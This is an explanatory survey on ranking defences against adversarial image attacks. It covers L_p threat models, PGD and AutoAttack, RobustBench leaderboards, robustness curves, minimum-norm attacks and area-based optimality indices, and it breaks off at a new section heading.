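# Ranking defences against adversarial images: how fixed L_p bounds can mislead, and what perceptual and unbounded tests add

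## What a fixed-size robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied this weakness of neural networks since 2013, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on it at more than 3,000.

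Small changes to images can make an unprotected classifier fail completely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy drops to zero if an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard described in the paper of the same name, ranks that network last, below 98 defences.

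A defence is a training method or added component meant to keep a classifier accurate under attack. Most work on defences focuses on adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also mentions methods that clean up an image before classification and detectors that flag suspicious inputs.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for comparing defences: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. The second reason applies even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly.

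Any of these comparisons needs a threat model, a statement of how the attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows. Without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Evaluations usually make the harshest assumption about knowledge, which is that the attacker has the network's whole design and all its parameters ("white-box" access). They usually restrict the attacker's changes with a fixed limit on size.

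### Measuring the size of a change

To a computer, a greyscale image is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel, usually in steps of 1/255. A change to the image is another list, δ, of the amounts added to each pixel. An L_p norm boils that list down to a single size:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the L_p norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates, so L_infinity is the size of the largest change. L_0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that changed at all.

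Suppose three pixels change by +6/255, −3/255 and +2/255 and the rest do not change. Then L_0 is 3, L_1 is 11/255 (0.043), L_2 is √(36 + 9 + 4)/255 = 7/255 (0.027), and L_infinity is 6/255 (0.024). Brightening all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image by 6/255 gives the same L_infinity, but L_2 rises to 0.75, L_1 to about 24 and L_0 to 1,024. The two changes are therefore the same size under an L_infinity limit, although the brightening is far larger by the other three measures.

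The perturbation size ε is the largest change the threat model allows, and the L_p ball is the set of all images within ε of the original. An L_infinity ball and an L_2 ball can each contain images that the other excludes. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by the L_infinity limit of 8/255 produces an L_2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L_2 limit of 0.5 that leaderboards use. But the L_2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L_infinity limit permits.

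### Robust accuracy, and the attacks that estimate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. For n test images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, let "correct" equal 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 if it does not. Then:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { correct(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The minimum makes this a worst-case measure. If any δ in the ball fools the model, that image counts as an error, even if most other δ are harmless. The formula averages only across images. At ε = 0 it gives ordinary "clean" accuracy, and the value cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one.

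Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method avoids a blow-up in running time) even for a network with a single layer. Testers therefore search the ball for a bad δ, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier puts little probability on the right label, and it runs as follows:

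1. Start from a random change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back: trim any total change larger than ε to ε, and any colour value outside the valid range to its edge.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For L_infinity, steps 2 to 4 amount to δ ← project(δ + α · sign(∇L)). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 in training. A colour value that starts unchanged and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would bring the total change to 10/255, so the projection reduces it to 8/255.

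Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max { L(f_θ(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Madry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different random starts often end at solutions of comparable quality, which is decent evidence that the inner search works on their networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the customary ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. The training also uses a particular norm and ε, generally the same ones as the test.

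An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it fools the classifier on 40 images out of 100, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists in the ball, or that the search missed one. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has both a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64% from attacks, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The tradeoff for this certainty is a clean accuracy of 44.73%. For most other networks on the leaderboard, the lower bound is missing or too loose to help.

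An upper bound on robust accuracy can be far too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested one defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. An improved PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The network's raw outputs were so large that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, was enough to make PGD work again.

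Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 defended models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. It remains the default, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark.

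### From accuracy to a ranking

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and ranks them by robust accuracy. Its L_infinity limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger dataset of higher-resolution photographs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, on the assumption that such small changes should not alter an image's true label. They accept only models with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because defences that violate these rules often make standard attacks fail without being more robust. Outsiders may submit stronger attacks on a listed model, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy obtained.

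In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 ranking with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a copy of the project's documentation, lists a model from *MIMIR* (2023) first at 59.68% and another at 59.56%. The documentation's sample command tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which would make the lead six images. Bunzel's survey of July 2026 found 186 robust models in the four L_infinity and L_2 tracks, none newer than 2024. The rankings also omit some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a billion-parameter model, more than eleven points above the listed leader.

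Even on CIFAR-10, the question of which defence leads has two answers. In *MeanSparse*, Amini and colleagues (2024) added an operator to networks that others had already adversarially trained. The operator suppresses small variations in the networks' internal features, and adding it raised accuracy under AutoAttack on all three datasets. Later attacks were adapted to the operator and compute gradients through a smooth approximation of it. The figures below combine the paper's claims with current RobustBench entries, including those in its CIFAR-100 table.

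| Dataset | Original network | With the operator, under AutoAttack | With the operator, lowest accuracy on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

On every dataset, the gain turned into a small loss. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack, still ranks the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench ranks it second. Another network in the same table, which has a differential-equation layer, would rank fifth under AutoAttack (71.28%) but ranks sixteenth after a stronger attack (64.20%).

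A ranking by robust accuracy also doesn't show how much accuracy a defence loses on clean images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 L_infinity entries were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. This loss can matter when choosing between two entries. MixedNUTS, a mixture of a robust and a standard classifier, ranks sixth with 69.71% robust accuracy but has 95.19% clean accuracy. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that MixedNUTS labels more images correctly than the leader does if fewer than about 27% of incoming images are under attack.

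### What the case for L_p bounds supports

The L_p convention has many critics, and its defenders mostly concede the criticism. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still recommend working on it, and there are good reasons to do so. The limit is exact, so two laboratories can test the same claim and a single counterexample can refute it. The quantity to be measured is mathematically well defined even where nobody can compute it. Vague alternatives ("any change a person would not mind") lack these advantages, and the field needed a precise standard to test against because most of its proposed defences had failed within months.

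They also argue that robustness to L_p changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails against L_p changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small L_p changes as necessary but not sufficient.

If a realistic attacker can make every change in the L_p ball and some others, a defence's accuracy against that attacker is at most its L_p robust accuracy. For example, if two hypothetical defences, A and B, score 60% and 50% on the L_p test, then A can score at most 60% against the realistic attacker and B at most 50%. But A might score 20% and B 45%, which would reverse their L_p ranking. Concluding that A is better against this attacker would require a lower bound on A's accuracy that is above B's upper bound, and an L_p test provides no lower bound for any wider threat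 model.

So the necessary-condition argument can rule out weak defences, such as one on the CIFAR-10 table with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy. It doesn't help choose between defences with 73.71% and 71.07% robust accuracy. It also assumes that attackers can make any change within the L_p ball. This is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't hold for someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because they don't control individual pixels.

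None of this makes a stated L_p result false. Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within the threat model its designers declared. Adversarial examples outside that model are useful to know about, but they do not refute the claim. Readers go wrong when they treat a ranking of defences for one L_p ball as a general ranking.

### Misranking and its four sources

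A benchmark misranks two defences when it orders them differently from how they would rank under the threat model one cares about, so whether a ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. RobustBench's documentation reports a test of four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network, which has zero robust accuracy at 8/255, classified 74.4% of the foggy images correctly. Three adversarially trained networks, with L_infinity robust accuracies of 59.53%, 53.42% and 49.25%, classified 31.1%, 22.0% and 38.8% correctly, respectively. For a camera that must cope with fog but not with attackers, the leaderboard ranks the best of the four networks last and the second best third. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of image corruption, so the reversal applies to fog and not to natural corruption in general.

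For someone who does face an attacker, a fixed-size L_p ranking can mislead because of the chosen size, a weak attack, the chosen distance, or images whose label has changed.

The choice of ε matters because a leaderboard tests each defence at only one perturbation size, and the ranking of two defences can reverse at another size if their robustness curves (robust accuracy plotted against perturbation size) cross. Robust accuracy can fall sharply as the limit grows. Croce and Hein tested one version of JEM, a classifier that doubles as an image generator, and measured robust accuracy of 47.97% with a limit of 4/255 and 9.92% with 8/255.

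A weak attack can misrank defences even when the threat model is right. Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, against 47.04% for the older network of Madry and colleagues. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the figures are 36.64% and 44.04%, which reverses the ranking. The software implementation of an attack can also distort results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they come, over a range of perturbation sizes, to the best result of all attacks combined. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one public code library and 26% in another. A laboratory that used the second library could overestimate its defence without knowing it.

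The choice of distance is a separate problem that better attacks won't fix. Even if we knew exactly how a model behaves on every image inside the L_infinity ball at 8/255, we wouldn't know how it behaves on images just outside it, including some that are well inside the L_2 ball. Some robustness carries over to other norms. Wang's networks, trained against L_infinity changes only, beat the previous best networks of that kind by about 14 points on L_2 attacks and 13 on L_1. But the norms measure changes to pixels, and for many purposes the relevant limit is how different the picture looks. Possible measures of that include SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which computes a distance from a neural network's internal activations.

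Finally, the attack may change what the picture shows. AutoAttack beat Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those images, their answers indicated that 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some had become unreadable, and others clearly showed a different animal or vehicle. Without these 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small and used in-house judges, but the correction is larger than the gap between first and eighth place on the leaderboard. On such images, a classifier earns the point only by giving the original label, even though people no longer would. Since AutoAttack builds its images separately for each network, the share that no longer fit their labels can differ between defences. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier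 work in which attacks on robustly trained networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the error may well be largest near the top of the leaderboard.

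## Testing over the whole range of perturbation sizes

A leaderboard reports robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly, at one fixed perturbation size. A tester can instead find the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. The tester can then compute robust accuracy at any size by counting the images whose smallest perturbation is larger than that size, and doesn't have to choose between 4/255 and 8/255 before running the test.

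### From smallest changes to a curve

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. The image survives an attack of size ε exactly when d(x) is larger than ε. For n test images, the robustness curve is therefore:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / n

Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, face the same five images. Their smallest L_infinity changes, in units of 1/255, are:

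| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 9.8 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 12.2 |

Counting the entries above each size gives the two curves:

| Model | ε = 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Model A leads by 20 points at 8/255, the size a leaderboard would use. The models tie at 9/255, B is ahead at 10/255, and its lead reaches 40 points at 12/255. Fooling A takes a moderate perturbation on every image, whereas a small one fools B on two images and only a large one does on the other three.

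The averages in the first table equal the areas under the two curves, because each image adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from 0 to d(x). B is the better model when ranked by area.

### How attacks find the smallest change

PGD works at a fixed perturbation size, so it does not give d(x) directly. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) sorts the gradient-based ones into three families. Soft-constraint attacks minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's confidence in the right label, which requires tuning the weight for each image. Boundary attacks, such as the FAB attack in AutoAttack, move along the border between two labels towards the point nearest the original image. Projected-gradient attacks run something like PGD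 inside a ball that grows and shrinks.

Their own attack, FMN, is of the projected-gradient kind. Its loss is the model's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label, which turns negative as soon as the model errs. It works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image, with ε = 0.
2. If the attack has not yet fooled the model, estimate how far away the nearest error is by treating the loss as a straight slope (current size of the change, plus the loss divided by the length of its gradient), and set ε to that estimate.
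3. If the model misclassifies the current image, record the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink ε by a small percentage.
4. If the attack has fooled the model before but the current image is back on the correct side, enlarge ε by a small percentage.
5. Take one PGD-style step inside the ball of size ε, in the direction that lowers this loss.
6. Repeat from step 2 with smaller adjustments each time.

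The image ends up oscillating around the boundary between correct and incorrect classification, and the smallest recorded change that causes an error is the estimate of d(x). One run covers every perturbation size, which is Pintor and colleagues' main argument for attacks of this type. A tester who only has PGD can run it once for each size of interest, or do a binary search on ε for each image.

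Like any attack result, the measured accuracy curve is an upper bound on the true one. A curve also allows checks on the attack that a single number does not. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack's success rate must not fall as the allowed perturbation grows, and that accuracy should drop to the level of guessing at large sizes. At an L_infinity size of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. They advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is probably broken.

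### Crossings in theory and in small networks

The case for using curves rather than single perturbation sizes comes mainly from *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020). The paper begins with toy data that two classifiers separate perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and one with a wavy boundary. At some size ε, the wavy classifier makes no errors and the smooth one fails on half the points. At 2ε the ranking reverses, because the wavy classifier fails on every point while the smooth one still fails on half.

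They then prove a general version. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every size in the first set and the other has the lower error at every size in the second. The proof puts all the data on a line, with an empty gap between the left class and the right class. One classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the gap and the other's is at the right edge, so small changes can fool the first only on points of the left class and the second only on points of the right class. Placing points at chosen distances from the two edges then sets the perturbation sizes at which each classifier's accuracy drops.

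So a ranking at any finite list of sizes guarantees nothing about the ranking at sizes in between. The theorem does not establish how large the reversals are, but frequent ones must be small. Robust accuracy never rises with ε, so a model that loses the lead can regain it only after its rival's accuracy has fallen further. If the lead is at least ten percentage points each time, two models can alternate in first place over at most ten sizes.

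Risse and colleagues found large crossings on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, for five networks under L_infinity attacks. KW is a training method based on provable bounds. The two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images, and one of them also uses adversarial training.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
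|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR for all norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. It leads KW by 5 points at the smallest size, but trails it by 11 at the middle size and 19 at the largest. With 10,000 test images, these gaps are too large to be noise. All three sizes were in normal use at the time, so three papers that each chose a different one in good faith could have published three different rankings.

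The networks are only of historical interest. They had two convolutional layers, and the adversarially trained one was 8% accurate at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 44% for the much larger network of Madry and colleagues. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings, so the true errors may be higher.

Risse and colleagues also noticed that on two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), the curves for one method bend at about the perturbation size used in training. A method can push the decision boundary just past the size used in the test, and so score well without making the network much harder to fool with larger perturbations. Six years later, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) trained Fashion-MNIST networks at sizes of 0.1 and 0.2 and again found that robustness at one size does not carry over to another.

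Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 defences, drew curves for all of them, and reported crossings among better-known defences. Their example compares PGD adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that adds a separate term for stability. Under white-box L_infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES is more accurate at 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Their other figures imply another crossing at a smaller perturbation size, making at least two in total. PGD training is more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 84.9%), but TRADES is more accurate at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%) under BIM, an attack almost identical to PGD.

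The crossing at the large end is less worrying because at 38/255, nearly five times the usual limit, some pictures may no longer show what their labels say. The same table of results contains a more practical case. RSE, a defence that averages predictions over random noise, has 86.1% clean accuracy, against 66.3% for a provable defence of the same family as KW. At 8/255 under BIM, the provable defence leads by 34.3% to 23.5%. RSE's lead of about 20 points becomes a deficit of about 11 within the commonly tested range. RSE still does better on the median smallest change (0.018 against 0.016), so two standard one-number summaries rank the defences differently.

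Dong and colleagues urged researchers to report results mainly as curves, and Carlini and colleagues had given similar advice earlier in 2019, but few followed it. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 used a single perturbation size and five examined the range thoroughly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and still presents this as a difference from many existing works.

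### Thirty defences, four norms and an index

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether today's leaderboards are wrong, a question that crossings among the small networks of 2020 do not answer. Scionis and colleagues measured curves for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 (numbered C1 to C20) and 10 on ImageNet (I1 to I10) under L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_infinity, with 1,000 images for each dataset.

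Their attack is an ensemble drawn from seven minimum-norm methods. Most of the methods can be run in a basic form, from random starting points, or aimed at a particular wrong label. Each run may use at most 1,000 queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. A greedy procedure starts with an empty ensemble and keeps adding or lengthening whichever run brings the most improvement per query, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. In the largest L_infinity ensemble, 7,500 of the 12,000 queries go to a version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD that Scionis and colleagues converted into a minimum-norm attack, and 1,000 go to FMN.

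"Improvement" needs a yardstick, and they took theirs from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*. For each image, take the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. The curve made from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of the model's robustness that the pool can produce. The Attack Optimality Index compares an attack's own curve with that frontier:

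AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack frontier)

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy and ε_min is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that never fools the model within that range scores 0.

The ensembles were chosen on 17 of the defences and tested on the other 13. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. By this index, the 12,000-query ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out defences in L_1, on 12 in L_2 and on 10 in L_infinity. At the usual L_infinity sizes, however, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13, and its estimates of robust accuracy were on average 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's, so someone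 who only wants the L_infinity figure at 8/255 has no reason to switch.

To rank defences, they turn the same idea round. For each image, take the largest of the smallest changes across all models, as if the best defence for that image were always on duty. These distances give the defence frontier, and each model's score is its share of the area:

d*(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

Defense Optimality Index (DOI) = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

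In the five-image example, the frontier distances are 6, 9, 14, 18 and 24, which average 14.2. Model A scores 9.8/14.2 = 69% and model B scores 12.2/14.2 = 86%.

All models share the same denominator, and the area under a complete curve is the average of d(x), so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by the average smallest change. Carlini and colleagues had already called the mean or median distance the most useful single number for attacks without a size limit. The score itself is less new in 2026 than the common pool of models and the strong, practical-to-run attack used to measure the distance.

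The curves also let a tester stop early, because more queries can only lower a curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can drop the new defence. Scionis and colleagues show this for C9 against C6 in L_infinity. The argument holds as long as nobody finds a better attack on the established defence, because its curve is also an upper bound.

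### How far the order really changes

Scionis and colleagues describe rankings based on a single perturbation size as highly unstable. When they reran AutoAttack at ten sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks under L_2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under L_infinity.

Changes in rank can exaggerate the differences between defences, though. At the standard L_2 size of 0.5, eleven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences have a robust accuracy between 58% and 69%, and only 3.4 points separate the ninth from the fourteenth, so a small change in accuracy can move a defence five ranks. The range of sizes also includes small perturbations, where the order largely follows clean accuracy, and large ones, where every model misclassifies most images.

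A stricter test compares every pair of defences to see whether the index reverses the order they have at the standard size. The table shows the results of this test for the 12,000-query ensemble, leaving out pairs that tie at that size.

| Dataset and norm | Standard size | Pairs reversed | Largest lead reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity | 8/255 | 4 of 187 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 | 0.5 | 28 of 190 | 11.4 points |
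| CIFAR-10, L_1 | 12 | 2 of 186 | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet, L_infinity | 4/255 | 4 of 45 | 2.8 points |
| ImageNet, L_2 | 3.0 | 2 of 45 | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet, L_1 | 40 | 2 of 45 | 0.9 points |

In five of the six rows, ranking by the index gives nearly the same order, and the pairs it reverses already had similar scores. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so several of these differences may be due to chance. For L_infinity on CIFAR-10, the most closely followed ranking in the field, no defence moves by more than two places, so the ranking is not just a result of choosing 8/255, at least for these 20 models.

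First place is another matter, and it changes in L_infinity on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, C6 is third at 8/255 with 66.7%, behind C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%), but it has the best index by a clear margin (87.7% against 83.8% and 83.7%). On ImageNet, I3 comes first at 4/255 and fourth by the index:

| ImageNet defence | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
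| I10 | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| I2 | 46.1% | 65.9% |
| I1 | 45.3% | 74.1% |

At 4/255, I3 leads I9 by one image in a thousand, but by area I9 leads by almost nine points. A buyer who saw only the result at 4/255 would treat them as equals, although I9 withstands considerably larger changes on average. I1 and I2 also swap places, with a gap of 0.8 points at 4/255 and a gap of 8.2 points in the opposite direction in the index.

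Scionis and colleagues saw just one L_infinity pair, I1 and I3, reverse only beyond the standard size. I3 leads by 8.8 points at 4/255 and I1 overtakes it at larger sizes, but the areas are within a point of each other, with I3 still ahead. The index therefore doesn't count this pair as a reversal, although it is the largest crossing they report for L_infinity.

The L_2 results on CIFAR-10 do support the claim of instability. C8, trained against L_1 changes, ranks fourteenth at a perturbation size of 0.5, with 62.2%, but third by the index, with 73.9%. C2 ranks second at 0.5, with 73.4%, but falls behind C8 on the index, with 70.4%. C9, trained against L_1, L_2 and L_infinity changes together, trails C19 by 58.9% to 70.3% at 0.5 but has a slightly larger area, 60.4% to 59.5%, because its gains over C19 on larger changes outweigh its losses on small ones.

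C8 or C9 appears in 19 of the 28 reversed pairs. Both were trained differently from most of the pool, in which 12 of the 20 networks trained only against L_infinity changes. The large crossings in the older studies were also between different methods, such as provable training and adversarial training. Defences built in similar ways probably have curves of similar shape, so one perturbation size ranks them about as well as any other. Relying on a single size is risky when comparing different kinds of defence, which is when a ranking would be most useful.

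Changing the norm affects the defences' ranks more than changing the perturbation size does. By the index, C6 ranks first in L_infinity but thirteenth in L_0, fourteenth in L_1 and sixteenth in L_2. C8 ranks first in L_1 but sixteenth in L_infinity. On ImageNet, I4, I9 and I10 do well in all four norms, so a defence does not have to specialise in particular norms.

### What one area score leaves out

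A curve contains everything needed to compare two defences under a given norm, except that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Taking the area under the curve reduces it to one number, which brings back some of the problems of testing at a single fixed bound.

The score depends on which defences are in the pool, so adding a stronger one raises the frontier and lowers every other model's percentage. The order of the existing models does not change, because they all share the denominator, but scores from papers that use different pools are not comparable. Scionis and colleagues plan to keep a fixed reference pool for that reason. The score also depends on the pool of attacks, and this is harder to fix. All seven attacks follow gradients, and the paper concedes that defences which obscure their gradients would get curves that are too high.

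The area also mixes clean accuracy with robustness, because an image that the model misclassifies before any perturbation adds nothing to it. Cinà and colleagues warned that areas from different models are not directly comparable for this reason. Their objection matters for judging attacks, which is the purpose of their benchmark. When judging defences, one can reasonably want clean errors to count, but a higher index may then partly reflect better accuracy on unperturbed images. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes a related score, also a single number, that averages the model's confidence instead of its accuracy over the range of sizes.

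An area also doesn't show where on the curve a defence is strong. C8 beats C2 by area in L_2, but an attacker limited to changes of 0.5 would do much better against C8. Scionis and colleagues make the same point and advise choosing a defence by the part of the curve that matters for its intended use. That means picking a range of perturbation sizes, which the index was supposed to make unnecessary.

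Research on randomised smoothing shows that comparing defences by an average distance can mislead badly. This defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which gives a provable distance within which the answer cannot change. Researchers long compared such defences by the average of these distances. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier which always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily high average. They then discarded hard images during training, gave extra weight to easy ones, and achieved the highest average reported for CIFAR-10. Of ten papers that claimed the state of the art with customised models, seven relied on this average without showing an improvement at every distance.

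Part of that failure is specific to smoothing, where the provable distance rises steeply as the vote nears unanimity, but the constant classifier is a problem for any average distance. A CIFAR-10 model that labels every image "cat" has 10% robust accuracy at every perturbation size, so its curve never reaches zero, and neither does the defence frontier. The area under its curve up to 1, the largest possible L_infinity change, is 0.10. For comparison, the median smallest adversarial change that Dong and colleagues measured for TRADES under BIM was 0.037. Nobody would submit such a model, but a less extreme defence that loses accuracy on difficult images and becomes very stable on easy ones would also raise the index.

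The reason is how much weight an area gives to large changes. In the five-image example, more than half of model B's area comes from sizes above 8/255. If the area stops at 8/255, A wins by 7.6 to 5.8. If it stops at 16/255, B wins by 10.2 to 9.8, and the two are level at 15/255. The end point decides the ranking, much as ε did. In the index, the end point is the smallest size at which every model fails on every image, so it depends on the one image that needs the largest change to fool a model.

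That point may lie well beyond any sensible limit. Risse and colleagues found that the closest pair of images from different classes in their CIFAR-10 sample was 0.27 apart in L_infinity. At half that distance, about 34/255, an attacker can turn either image into the same halfway picture, and no classifier can label that picture correctly for both. In their collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair was only 0.07 apart, so the same problem arises at about 9/255. Carlini and colleagues add that noise of 0.2 (51/255) makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. An area that extends this far gives a model credit for keeping the original label on images that may no longer fit it.

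## Checking that equal norms look equal and keep the label

Robust accuracy is only meaningful if the original labels are still correct for the images in the ball. Nobody can look at every image in a ball, so testers assume that a small norm means a small visible change. But two pictures with a small norm between them can show different things, and the test then penalises a classifier for answering as a person would. The norm can also be large between pictures that look the same, in which case the test leaves out attacks it should include.

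### A shifted digit and an added stroke

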